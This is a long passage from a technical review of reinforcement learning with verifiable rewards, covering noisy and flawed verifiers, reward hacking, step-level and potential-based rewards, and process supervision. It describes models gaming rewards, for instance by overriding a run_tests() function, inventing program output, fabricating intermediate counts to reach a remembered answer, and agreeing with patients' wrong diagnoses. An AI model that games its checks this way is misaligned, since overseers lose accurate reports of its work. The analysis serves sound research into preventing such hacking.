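Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. Each time a problem came up, they flipped all of its rewards with a fixed probability, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With a flip rate of 40%, it still peaked at 72.02%. At that rate a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so right answers still earn more, though the gap is a fifth of its normal size. At 50% the gap is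 zero, and training collapsed.

Most of the climb from 5% doesn't depend on rewarding right answers, which makes the result less impressive. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. The robustness also depends on the model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), methods that train Qwen2.5 on noisy or random rewards fail to transfer to the Llama and OLMo model families. One suspected reason is that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that such contamination can't be the whole explanation, and that robustness depends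 on how well the model already handles the type of task.

Rad and colleagues tested their theory, in which Youden's index J determines the direction of learning, by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting and no penalty for drift. Unlike Lv and colleagues, they flipped the reward of each output separately. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The variance column in the table is calculated from that success rate and the error rates, pooled over all problems.

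| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Reward variance at the start | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.11 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 0.04 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.24 | 0.2% |

Accuracy follows J, not the variance. The reward with the lowest variance, 0.04, came third in accuracy. The rewards in the last two rows have nearly the same variance, but one model barely changed and the other almost stopped producing correct programs.

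Variance seems to affect learning speed. The two settings with a J of 0.3 have the same gap between right and wrong programs, but GRPO divides that gap by the standard deviation, which is about 0.19 when the verifier's only errors are rejecting right programs and 0.44 when its only errors are accepting wrong ones. The noisier setting should therefore learn less than half as fast at first, and it gained 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the other. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about whether all the settings with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, since their runs were too short to tell.

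### When random errors cost more

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that flipping test results separately for each output does more damage than flipping them for a whole group, although Lv and colleagues thought separate flips would do little harm. They trained Qwen3 8B on the short MBPP programming problems, where the reward is mainly the share of unit tests passed. With clean rewards, the final validation score was 0.884. Flipping all of a group's results together 10% of the time left it at 0.883, but flipping each output's results separately at the same rate lowered it to 0.863. Separate flips of single test results lowered it to 0.852. They ran each kind of separate flip only twice.

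Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times its value without flips, so a flip rate of 10% weakens the signal by a fifth. Flipping rewards independently can also create differences within a group that had none. If all eight outputs are correct, a 10% flip rate changes at least one reward 57% of the time. If exactly one reward changes, that output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. These advantages average zero over many groups, but they add noise to the update, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves. Plesner and colleagues saw only small drops in performance from whole-group flips at rates up to 30%, and a clear drop at 40%.

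Other experiments found much larger losses. In tests by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drift and no clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit the gain from large changes in probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy results by about 6 points, so the set-up may explain part of the loss.

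Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections for random errors. In their experiments, uncorrected noise lowered final accuracy and damaged abilities outside the training task. According to the survey, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. However, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, note that a correction recovers the lost performance and in effect changes the learning rate. If so, much of the loss came from slower learning, although a developer with a fixed budget would still end up with a worse model.

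These experiments all measure accuracy. Random flips don't give the policy a shortcut to learn, so the results show how noise affects learning in general but can't show whether it makes the policy more likely to learn a shortcut when one is available.

### The same mistake every time

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of real errors, because a wrong entry in an answer key stays the same from one training step to the next. They started with maths problems that earlier researchers had labelled with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. About 16% of these "wrong" answers were right, which had made training on bad labels look less harmful than it was. After removing the correct answers, Zhu and Kang trained the same model on wrong labels only. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than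 a model trained on clean labels, and did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. With 10% wrong labels, the model scored an average of 1.5 points lower across five tests.

Real annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and found mistakes in 62% of them. Five models scored 5 to 12 points lower when trained on the original version than when trained on the corrected one.

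A wrong answer key adds no reward noise, which matters for the gradient-signal argument. It does harm because a wrong answer that the model already tends to produce earns a higher average reward than the right one. But each wrong label applies to only one problem, and a policy can gain much more from an error that it can trigger on every problem.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues added such errors to an otherwise exact verifier. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate as many of these problems as needed, with known answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four outputs per problem. The table shows the share of new problems that the models solved on the first attempt.

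| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula style | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
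| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the first kind of outcome a delay, in which accuracy stays below that of the clean run for a while but ends up at a similar level. They put all random errors in this category, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic rejections also caused only a delay, because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so almost no output earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repetitive English words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

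In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of the clean result. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every output earned a reward by about step 50, and training stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer led to a worse result, especially for OLMo, even though the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, here to almost nothing.

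The keyword verifiers add no reward noise, but they produced the worst results in the table. Accepting wrong answers at random is much noisier, but it lowered performance by only a few points.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

Both keywords guarantee the full reward, so expected reward alone doesn't explain why one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. The outcomes differed because of what else the model did when it used each keyword. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model opened with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a small program and made up the output. For the sum above, whose true answer is 79.637, the model wrote that the program had printed about −33.05.

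Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S_t

S_t is the set of sampled outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage an output would have under the exact verifier. Suppose 20% of all outputs are right, so the standard deviation is 0.4. If 30% of the outputs with the trigger are right, the trigger's conditional advantage is roughly (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = +0.25. If only 15% are right, it is about −0.13. Rewarding the trigger also reinforces some useful behaviour when its conditional advantage is positive, but mostly reinforces mistakes when it is negative.

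To test this, they trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They give four examples:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

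Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether or not they were common. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. If a phrase with a negative advantage was rare, the policy dropped it and learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a clean verifier.

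The last phrase, "Let me verify", is a problem for the simplest version of the view that expected reward decides what the policy learns. It would have earned full reward on every problem, more than actually doing the arithmetic ever did, but the policy still stopped using it. This fits better with the calculations in which a rare shortcut at first loses ground to more common valid solutions, and these runs lasted at most 300 steps. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole had no effect on it.

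The main results held across three seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. The triggers are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with ordinary verifiers. In one experiment, a language-model judge tended to approve outputs that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty outputs.

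### A loophole that pays only some of the time

One test in the appendix of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* bears directly on whether noise favours shortcuts. Egashira and colleagues made the loopholes unreliable, so that a wrong answer with the trigger earned the reward only with a certain probability. For "python", the results were:

| Chance that the loophole pays | Reward variance for a wrong answer with "python" | Outcome |
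|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Collapse |
| 80% | 0.16 | Long delay but no full collapse |
| 50% | 0.25 | Close to clean training, and the model no longer exploited the loophole |

The variances follow from the payout rates. At 80%, Qwen seemed at first to be collapsing, but its accuracy began to recover after about step 100 and reached a level somewhat below the clean run's. Results for "Certainly" and near misses also improved as the payout rate fell.

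The loophole did the least harm at 50%, where its reward was noisiest. Making the shortcut's reward less reliable protected the valid solution. If unreliable rewards made a policy settle on shortcuts, the loophole should have done the most harm at 50%.

Average reward explains the pattern. Honest attempts succeeded about 20% of the time at first and could reach about 90% with training, so their average reward could never exceed that of a loophole that was always rewarded. If the loophole was rewarded half the time, honest attempts became the better option once their success rate passed 50%, but at 80% this took much longer. Even at 50%, the loophole had the higher average reward at the start, but the policy evidently improved at arithmetic before use of the trigger could spread.

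The test doesn't isolate noise, because rewarding the loophole less often changes both the average reward and the variance. A cleaner test would compare a loophole that always earns a reward of 0.5 with one that earns 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If noise favours shortcuts, the unreliable loophole should spread more easily. The existing result shows only that the lower average mattered more than any advantage the shortcut gained from noise.

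Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the faulty verifier and the exact one, and the results give some support to the explanation by averages. Using the exact verifier every tenth step only slowed the collapse, as a wrong answer with "python" still earned an average reward of about 0.9. Using it every second step lowered that average to 0.5, the same as in the 50% test, and prevented the collapse. The noise pattern differed from the 50% test because switching verifiers affects every output in a step at once. In most of the switching runs, the policy still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

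### Harder problems

Making the honest task harder also changes the shortcut's lead, without altering the verifier. Wong, Engels and Nanda did this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 400 steps on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model's own code defined a function with that name, that function replaced the real tests. The model discovered this without any prompting or preparatory training. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, and others printed values without checking them.

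They ran each condition with ten seeds and counted a run as hacking if outputs that exploited the loophole came to outnumber correct ones, or if the model's answers degenerated. The hard and easy training sets each contained 992 problems. The variance and the shortcut's lead in the table are calculated from the starting success rates, assuming a reward of 0 or 1 and a shortcut that always works.

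| Training set | Success rate at the start | Reward variance | Shortcut's lead in average reward | Runs that hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 0.16 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Easy | 49% | 0.25 | 0.51 | 60% |

If a noisier outcome reward leads to hacking, the easy set should have produced more of it, whereas the hard set should have produced more if hacking depends on the lead in average reward. The hard set did produce more, and hacking began about 70 steps earlier there. Extending the runs on the easy set to 800 steps made little difference, so they didn't just need more time.

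With ten runs per condition, a split of ten to six is only modest evidence. If difficulty had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time. The evidence for the later onset is much stronger (p < 0.001).

The actual reward was also more complicated than the one in the table. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. If all the code compiles, the shortcut's lead is 2.4 points on the hard set and about 1.5 on the easy one, so the prediction doesn't change. Wong and colleagues put the honest success rate at about 35% when hacking emerged, so the lead at that point would be about 0.65 on the table's scale.

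More seriously, the table pools the variance over all problems, while GRPO uses the variance within each group. The easy set included problems that the model solved in all sixteen test attempts, so the average variance within groups could have been lower there. In that case, less hacking on the easy set would fit both explanations.

Group comparisons also suggest how shortcuts can gain an advantage on harder problems. If fifteen honest attempts at a problem fail and the sixteenth output overwrites the tests, that output gets an advantage of +3.87, assuming that all the programs compile. If eight of the fifteen honest attempts succeed, the shortcut gets only +0.88, the same as each valid solution. With success rates for each problem, one could calculate both the variance within groups and the shortcut's advantage, and so tell whether the two explanations make different predictions here.

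## Why step-level feedback might help: less variance or more information

The experiments with faulty verifiers gave one score per output. Chauhan's remedy is feedback on each step, which could help in two ways. It could make the update less noisy, as Chauhan argues, so that the policy needs fewer samples to learn what already earns a high reward. It could also add information that the outcome reward lacks, such as that a step is false. The difference matters when the outcome reward scores a shortcut as high as a valid solution, or higher, because with a less noisy update the policy then only learns that ranking faster.

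### One score for a thousand tokens

An outcome reward gives every token the same weight. If Sₜ is the gradient term of the token at position t, ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the REINFORCE update for an output of T tokens with reward R is R · (S₁ + … + S_T). Jang splits its variance into

Var(R · Σ Sₜ) = Σ Var(R·Sₜ) + 2 · Σ Cov(R·Sᵢ, R·Sⱼ), with the last sum over all pairs i < j

An output of T tokens has T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances, so 1,000 tokens give 499,500 covariances. If the covariances are all positive and of similar size, the total variance grows with the square of the length, which Jang calls the worst case.

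An outcome reward between 0 and 1 can't reach that worst case as long as the policy trains on its own samples. Given the text so far, Sₜ averages zero over the tokens the policy might write next. The terms for different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their sum equals the sum of their expected squared lengths. Multiplying the sum by a reward of at most 1 can't increase its expected squared length. If the terms stay about the same size, the variance therefore grows at most in proportion to T. *VL Norm* (2025) observed this linear growth in training with verifiable rewards, where outputs range from a few dozen tokens to several thousand.

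The original GRPO also divides each output's contribution by its length. That stops the growth, but it gives a rewarded shortcut of 100 tokens ten times as much weight per token as a rewarded solution of 1,000. This biases the average update and would do so even without any noise.

Now suppose that the verifier gives a separate reward for each of K steps, r₁ to r_K, and let Sₜ stand for all the tokens in step t. The simplest update multiplies every Sₜ by the total reward. But the reward for step two can't depend on what the policy writes in step three. Once the first two steps are on the page, r₂ is a fixed number and S₃ averages zero, so their product adds noise and nothing else. The trainer can drop it and, as in the step-level version of GRPO, weight each step only by the rewards from that step onwards, its *reward-to-go*:

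g = Σₜ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_K) · Sₜ

If every step reward carries independent noise of the same size, the simplest update contains K² noise terms of equal size and the reward-to-go version K(K + 1)/2. For four steps this is a reduction from 16 to 10, and for a hundred steps from 10,000 to 5,050, so the saving approaches one half. (Jang wrote the note to correct a podcast remark that had this comparison the wrong way round.)

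If the only reward, R, comes at the end, every reward-to-go equals R. The two updates are then identical, so treating the steps separately gains nothing. Lowering the variance this way requires rewards at earlier steps. Even then, the expected update stays the same, because the terms the trainer drops average to zero.

### What a step score can reveal

Step-level feedback can also help by revealing a mistake that the final result hides. Suppose a four-step solution counts the integer pairs, with x and y from −100 to 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A model that remembers the answer, 117, could invent two intermediate counts that fit it.

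| Step | Valid solution | Shortcut | Validity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factors the left side into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) | Does the same | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | Counts 67 pairs for the first factor | Claims 60 pairs | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | Counts 51 pairs for the second factor | Claims 58 pairs | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | Subtracts the double-counted pair: 67 + 51 − 1 = 117 | Does the same: 60 + 58 − 1 = 117 | 1 and 1 |

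Suppose the policy writes each of these outputs half the time. Both earn an outcome reward of 1, so the policy gets no update from that reward. With the validity scores, the rewards-to-go are 4, 3, 2, 1 for the valid solution and 2, 1, 1, 1 for the shortcut. Subtracting the average at each position gives weights of +1, +1, +0.5 and 0 for the valid solution and -1, -1, -0.5 and 0 for the shortcut. The first step is the same text in both outputs, so its two updates cancel. In step two, the update makes the valid solution's count more likely and the shortcut's invented count less likely. It does the same in step three with half the weight.

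Both verifiers always give the same output the same score, so noise plays no part in this example. The total validity score separates the shortcut from the valid solution because it is 4 for one output and 2 for the other, while the outcome reward is the same for both. The validity score therefore helps despite having more variance across the two outputs (1, compared with zero for the outcome reward).

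Giving rewards more often also doesn't help by itself. A trainer could give a reward of 0.25 for every step of any output that ends in 117. Both outputs would then earn four step rewards totaling 1, and the policy would again learn nothing from the difference between them.

### Step rewards that cancel out

There is a well-known class of step rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses for moving from one state to another. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). (If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).) Over an output with K steps, the bonuses add up to

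[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_K₋₁)] = Φ(s_K) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel when the bonuses are added up. If the final potential is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. The bonuses therefore change the total reward of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so the best answer stays the same. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which applies the theorem to language-model agents, requires a final potential of zero for this reason. A final potential that differed between outputs would act as a second outcome reward.

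The theorem is usually stated for the best policy, but Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper, that the same shift applies to every policy, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus, apart from one that only rescales the reward, can make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the problem. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, riding in circles earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential-based bonus, the cyclist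 would have lost as much riding away from the goal as it had gained riding towards it.

A natural potential for the counting problem is the estimated chance that the text so far will lead to the right answer. The table uses invented but plausible estimates, starting from 0.50. The reward for the last step includes the outcome reward of 1.

| Step | Chance after the step, valid | Reward, valid | Chance after the step, shortcut | Reward, shortcut |
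|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 4 | finished | 0.10 | finished | 0.02 |
| Total | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |

The invented count in step two earns more reward than the honest one, because a model that has started to work backwards from 117 is almost certain to reach it. The later steps cancel this difference, so the totals are equal.

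With policy gradients, potential-based bonuses leave the expected update unchanged throughout training and affect only its variance, as long as nothing is divided by the standard deviation. This is because the bonuses from step t onwards add up to minus the potential of the text before that step. The reward-to-go is therefore R minus a number that doesn't depend on what the policy writes next, and that number acts as a baseline. This can reduce the variance considerably. If the potential is the chance of success, and that chance is 0.9 after step three, the last step gets a weight of +0.1 when it succeeds and −0.9 when it fails. The mean square of these weights is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a fixed baseline of 0.5.

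For methods that store value estimates, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts from different estimates. Different starting estimates can affect what a short run learns, but they create no lasting preference for valid work.

Potential-based step rewards can thus speed up learning, but they can't rank a shortcut below a valid solution if the shortcut's outcome reward is equal or higher. *SHAPE* (2026) builds step rewards for language-model reasoning on this theory, but its discount factor depends on length, so the step rewards don't cancel in the same simple way. The validity scores in the four-step problem don't cancel, so they do rank the shortcut lower, with a total of 2 against 4 for the valid solution, where the outcome reward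 gave both 1. The scores can separate the two only because someone or something checked the counts.

The extra information also needs enough weight in the reward. In the earlier example, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the shortcut always works. Suppose the trainer adds λ times the average validity of the steps to the outcome reward, and this average is 0.9 for honest attempts and 0.5 for the shortcut. Honest attempts then get an average reward of 0.2 + 0.9λ, and the shortcut gets 1 + 0.5λ. Honest attempts get more only if λ is greater than 2, which means weighting step validity more than twice as heavily as the outcome.

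A step reward that can change the ranking of solutions can also make it worse, so it also matters that the trainer averages the step scores here. If it added them up, a solution padded with ten trivial but true steps would earn more than a concise one with four, much as the bicycle earned more by circling.

### A dense reward learned from successes

A recent method shows how much a step-level reward can achieve without any new information about validity. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, collect past attempts and divide them by outcome reward into successes and failures. For each action a in a state s, they compare how often it occurred in each group at the same point in the attempt. The reward is

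r(s, a) = r_outcome(s) + λ · clip( log( w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a) ) )

Here w⁺ is the share of successful attempts that took this action in this state, w⁻ is the share of failed ones, and the clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and +β. In practice there are too many states to calculate these shares by counting, so they train a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones and calculate the ratio from its output.

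These bonuses don't have to cancel, so the theorem on potentials doesn't cover them. Tsao and colleagues prove that, if every action has a fixed result, any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the outcome reward. The proof works because an action that once led to success can lead to success again. Actions in text generation also have fixed results, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. However, they tested only robots and leave language models to future work.

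With step-level feedback, a robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters needed about half as many steps to reach a 90% success rate on four simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, a smaller policy reached more than 80% success on all three tasks, including two it had failed to learn from the outcome reward alone.

The method offers no protection against shortcuts, though, because it counts every attempt with an outcome reward of 1 as a success. On the real arm, a person judged each attempt, so any attempt that fooled this person would have been added to the examples to imitate. The theorem also guarantees only that the new optimum is among the old ones. If a shortcut and a valid solution both earn the full outcome reward, the bonus may still favour one over the other.

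The example with the 20% success rate suggests that the dense reward would push the policy towards the shortcut from the first step, without any noise in the verifier and without violating the theorem. Out of 100 attempts, 50 use the shortcut and succeed, 10 are honest and succeed, and 40 are honest and fail. If all honest attempts begin with the same step, that step occurs in 10 of the 60 successes and all 40 failures, so the log of the ratio of these two rates is log(1/6), or about −1.8. The first step of the shortcut occurs in 50 successes and no failures, so it gets the highest possible bonus, +β.

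### Whether outcome feedback is statistically harder

If step-level feedback helped mainly by reducing noise, one would expect learning from outcomes to require far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, it doesn't. They consider a fixed collection of n outputs, each with H steps, where the learner sees only the total reward of each output. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the observed totals. It then uses these fitted step rewards as if a verifier had supplied them. For any policy π, the error in its estimated expected reward is at most about

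H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C measures coverage. To find C, one compares how often π takes each action in each state with how often the policy that produced the data did, and takes the largest ratio. If π often does something that hardly occurs in the data, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

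Step rewards can be recovered from totals, even though an error of +0.3 in one step and −0.3 in the next would cancel. The proof uses the fact that many paths can pass through the same state. If any first half of a path can combine with any second half, the totals are right for every combination only if the error is nearly the same across all first halves and nearly the same across all second halves. Constant errors in the two halves do no harm if they offset each other.

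Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H, the number of steps. But for a given error, their bound on the amount of data grows with H³, so a task with ten times as many steps could need a thousand times as many outputs. This is an upper limit, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

The coverage condition is a bigger problem for language models. If the state is the whole text so far, two outputs never share a state after the first word where they differ, so their halves can't be recombined. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, their condition essentially requires coverage of whole outputs, which is far more demanding. The result is more useful where different paths lead to the same state, as in robotics.

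It also concerns learning from a fixed data set, whereas GRPO produces new outputs as it goes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that explore. With good coverage, the two kinds of feedback are again almost equivalent. But the paper also constructs special two-step problems in which learning from outcome feedback takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, while learning from step rewards takes roughly the square of that number.

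These theorems don't address shortcuts, because they define the outcome reward as the sum of the true step rewards, so both kinds of feedback describe the same goal. In the four-step problem, such an outcome reward would be 4 for the valid solution and 2 for the shortcut, so the learner could tell them apart. The actual outcome reward is 1 for both, and no amount of outcome data can recover the difference. The theorems therefore weaken the argument that step-level feedback saves data, but not the argument that it provides more information.

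Developers often score a step by letting the model finish the solution from there many times and taking the share of correct endings. This share estimates the step's chance of success, known as its Q-value. Jia and colleagues also prove that using the Q-value as the reward for each step can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward. Rewarding the change in the chance of success, known as the step's advantage, keeps the best policy optimal because the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential.

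With the estimates in the table above, the Q-values add up to 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 1 = 3.30 for the valid solution and 0.60 + 0.95 + 0.98 + 1 = 3.53 for the shortcut, so this step-level reward would favour the invented counts. Rewarding the changes in Q-value instead gives 0.50 for both, so the theoretically sound version only restores the tie. Trained step-level reward models could break the tie if their training data record whether a step is true rather than whether it tends to precede a right answer.

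### The case for supervising process

People who work on AI safety had argued for feedback on steps for reasons unrelated to variance. In 2022 the research organisation Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, argued for systems that divide a task into parts people can understand, with direct supervision of each part. One reason was that some tasks, such as forecasts over several decades, have no outcome to learn from in time. The other was that systems trained on outcomes will eventually game the measure, because such measures don't fully distinguish "things seem good" from "things are good". For example, with enough optimisation, a system will tamper with a sensor if that is an easier way to a high score than doing the work.

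A noiseless outcome measure would be just as open to this kind of gaming. Ought's proposal also differs from adding step rewards to an outcome reward, because it protects against gaming largely by leaving the outcome out. As long as ending in 117 is rewarded, training can still reinforce the shortcut, whatever rewards are added for the steps. Ought concedes that leaving the outcome out has a drawback, since training directly on an outcome measure can almost always improve a system by that measure, and developers will be tempted to do so.

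In a strict version of the idea, an evaluator judges each proposed step before anyone carries it out, and the update changes only the behaviour that led to that step. A proposal to overwrite the test file then earns nothing for making the tests pass, because the evaluator scores it before the tests run. Each step is weighted by its own score alone, so the number of noise terms falls from K² to K, fewer than with the reward-to-go. But the protection comes from not rewarding an action for its later consequences, and the noise reduction is a by-product. A noisy evaluator would protect equally well if its judgements were right on average.

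Even this version faces serious objections. Each written step comes from a computation that nobody has supervised, so training on the evaluator's verdict favours steps that look good to the evaluator. In the counting problem, "60 pairs" looks as plausible as "67 pairs" until someone counts again. The pressure to game the measure moves to the individual steps, where it may do less damage. A model could also still acquire unwanted goals during training and act on them only in situations the evaluator never saw.

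Judging individual steps could also take a lot of work. Halfway through a long project, the model may have information that the evaluator lacks. It might propose an odd-looking experiment because the result would settle a question the evaluator hasn't come across. Without that background, the evaluator can't tell this proposal from many others that merely sound sensible, and so can't reward the model for choosing it. To judge such steps, the evaluator might have to repeat much of the project. If the evaluator approves only steps that are already easy to understand, the model gets no reward for proposing better ones that aren't.

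## Experiments with step-level rewards

Several groups have trained models on step-level scores, and their results seem contradictory unless two possible effects of these scores are considered separately. Step-level scores can make the reward *denser*, with more scores per output or more grades between failure and success, or they can add information about validity that the outcome reward lacks, or both.

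| | No information about validity | Information about validity |
|---|---|---|
| One score per output | Whether the final answer is right | A grade for the soundness of the whole derivation |
| Denser | Credit for each test passed, or for raising the chance of success | A verdict on each step |

If shortcuts come from a noisy, sparse reward, the denser rewards in the left-hand column should already reduce them.

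### Denser scores without a check on validity

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in an appendix to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their LeetCode environment, a model can replace the real tests with its own `run_tests()` function. They swapped the all-or-nothing reward for one proportional to the number of tests passed. Hacking became common slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and its final rate was about the same. The models ended up slightly better at the real task.

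The policy discovered the hack just as early as before. The small delay came afterwards, because the first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the higher average reward in each group, but under GRPO the advantage also depends on the spread of the scores. In the earlier example, where fifteen honest programs fail and a sixteenth overwrites the tests, the hack's advantage is +3.87. Partial credit would leave it at +3.87 if every honest program passed exactly half of its tests. If five of them pass 20% of the tests, five pass 50% and five pass 80%, the hack's advantage drops to +1.76. Here partial credit weakens the push towards the shortcut even though it raises the variance of the group's rewards from 0.059 to 0.071.

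Partial credit also led to a failure that Wong and colleagues didn't see with all-or-nothing rewards. In two runs, one of them in a version without the loophole, the outputs suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit.

Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one under partial credit, while it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked. The experiment measured how often the model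 met the constraints and didn't involve shortcuts.

In another environment from Wong and colleagues, partial credit rewards the shortcut itself. A model answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of these suggestions are wrong. The model earns 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. It learned to agree with the patient, which the researchers call a suboptimal strategy. But always agreeing earns 0.75 on average, so answering independently earns more only if the model is right more than 75% of the time.

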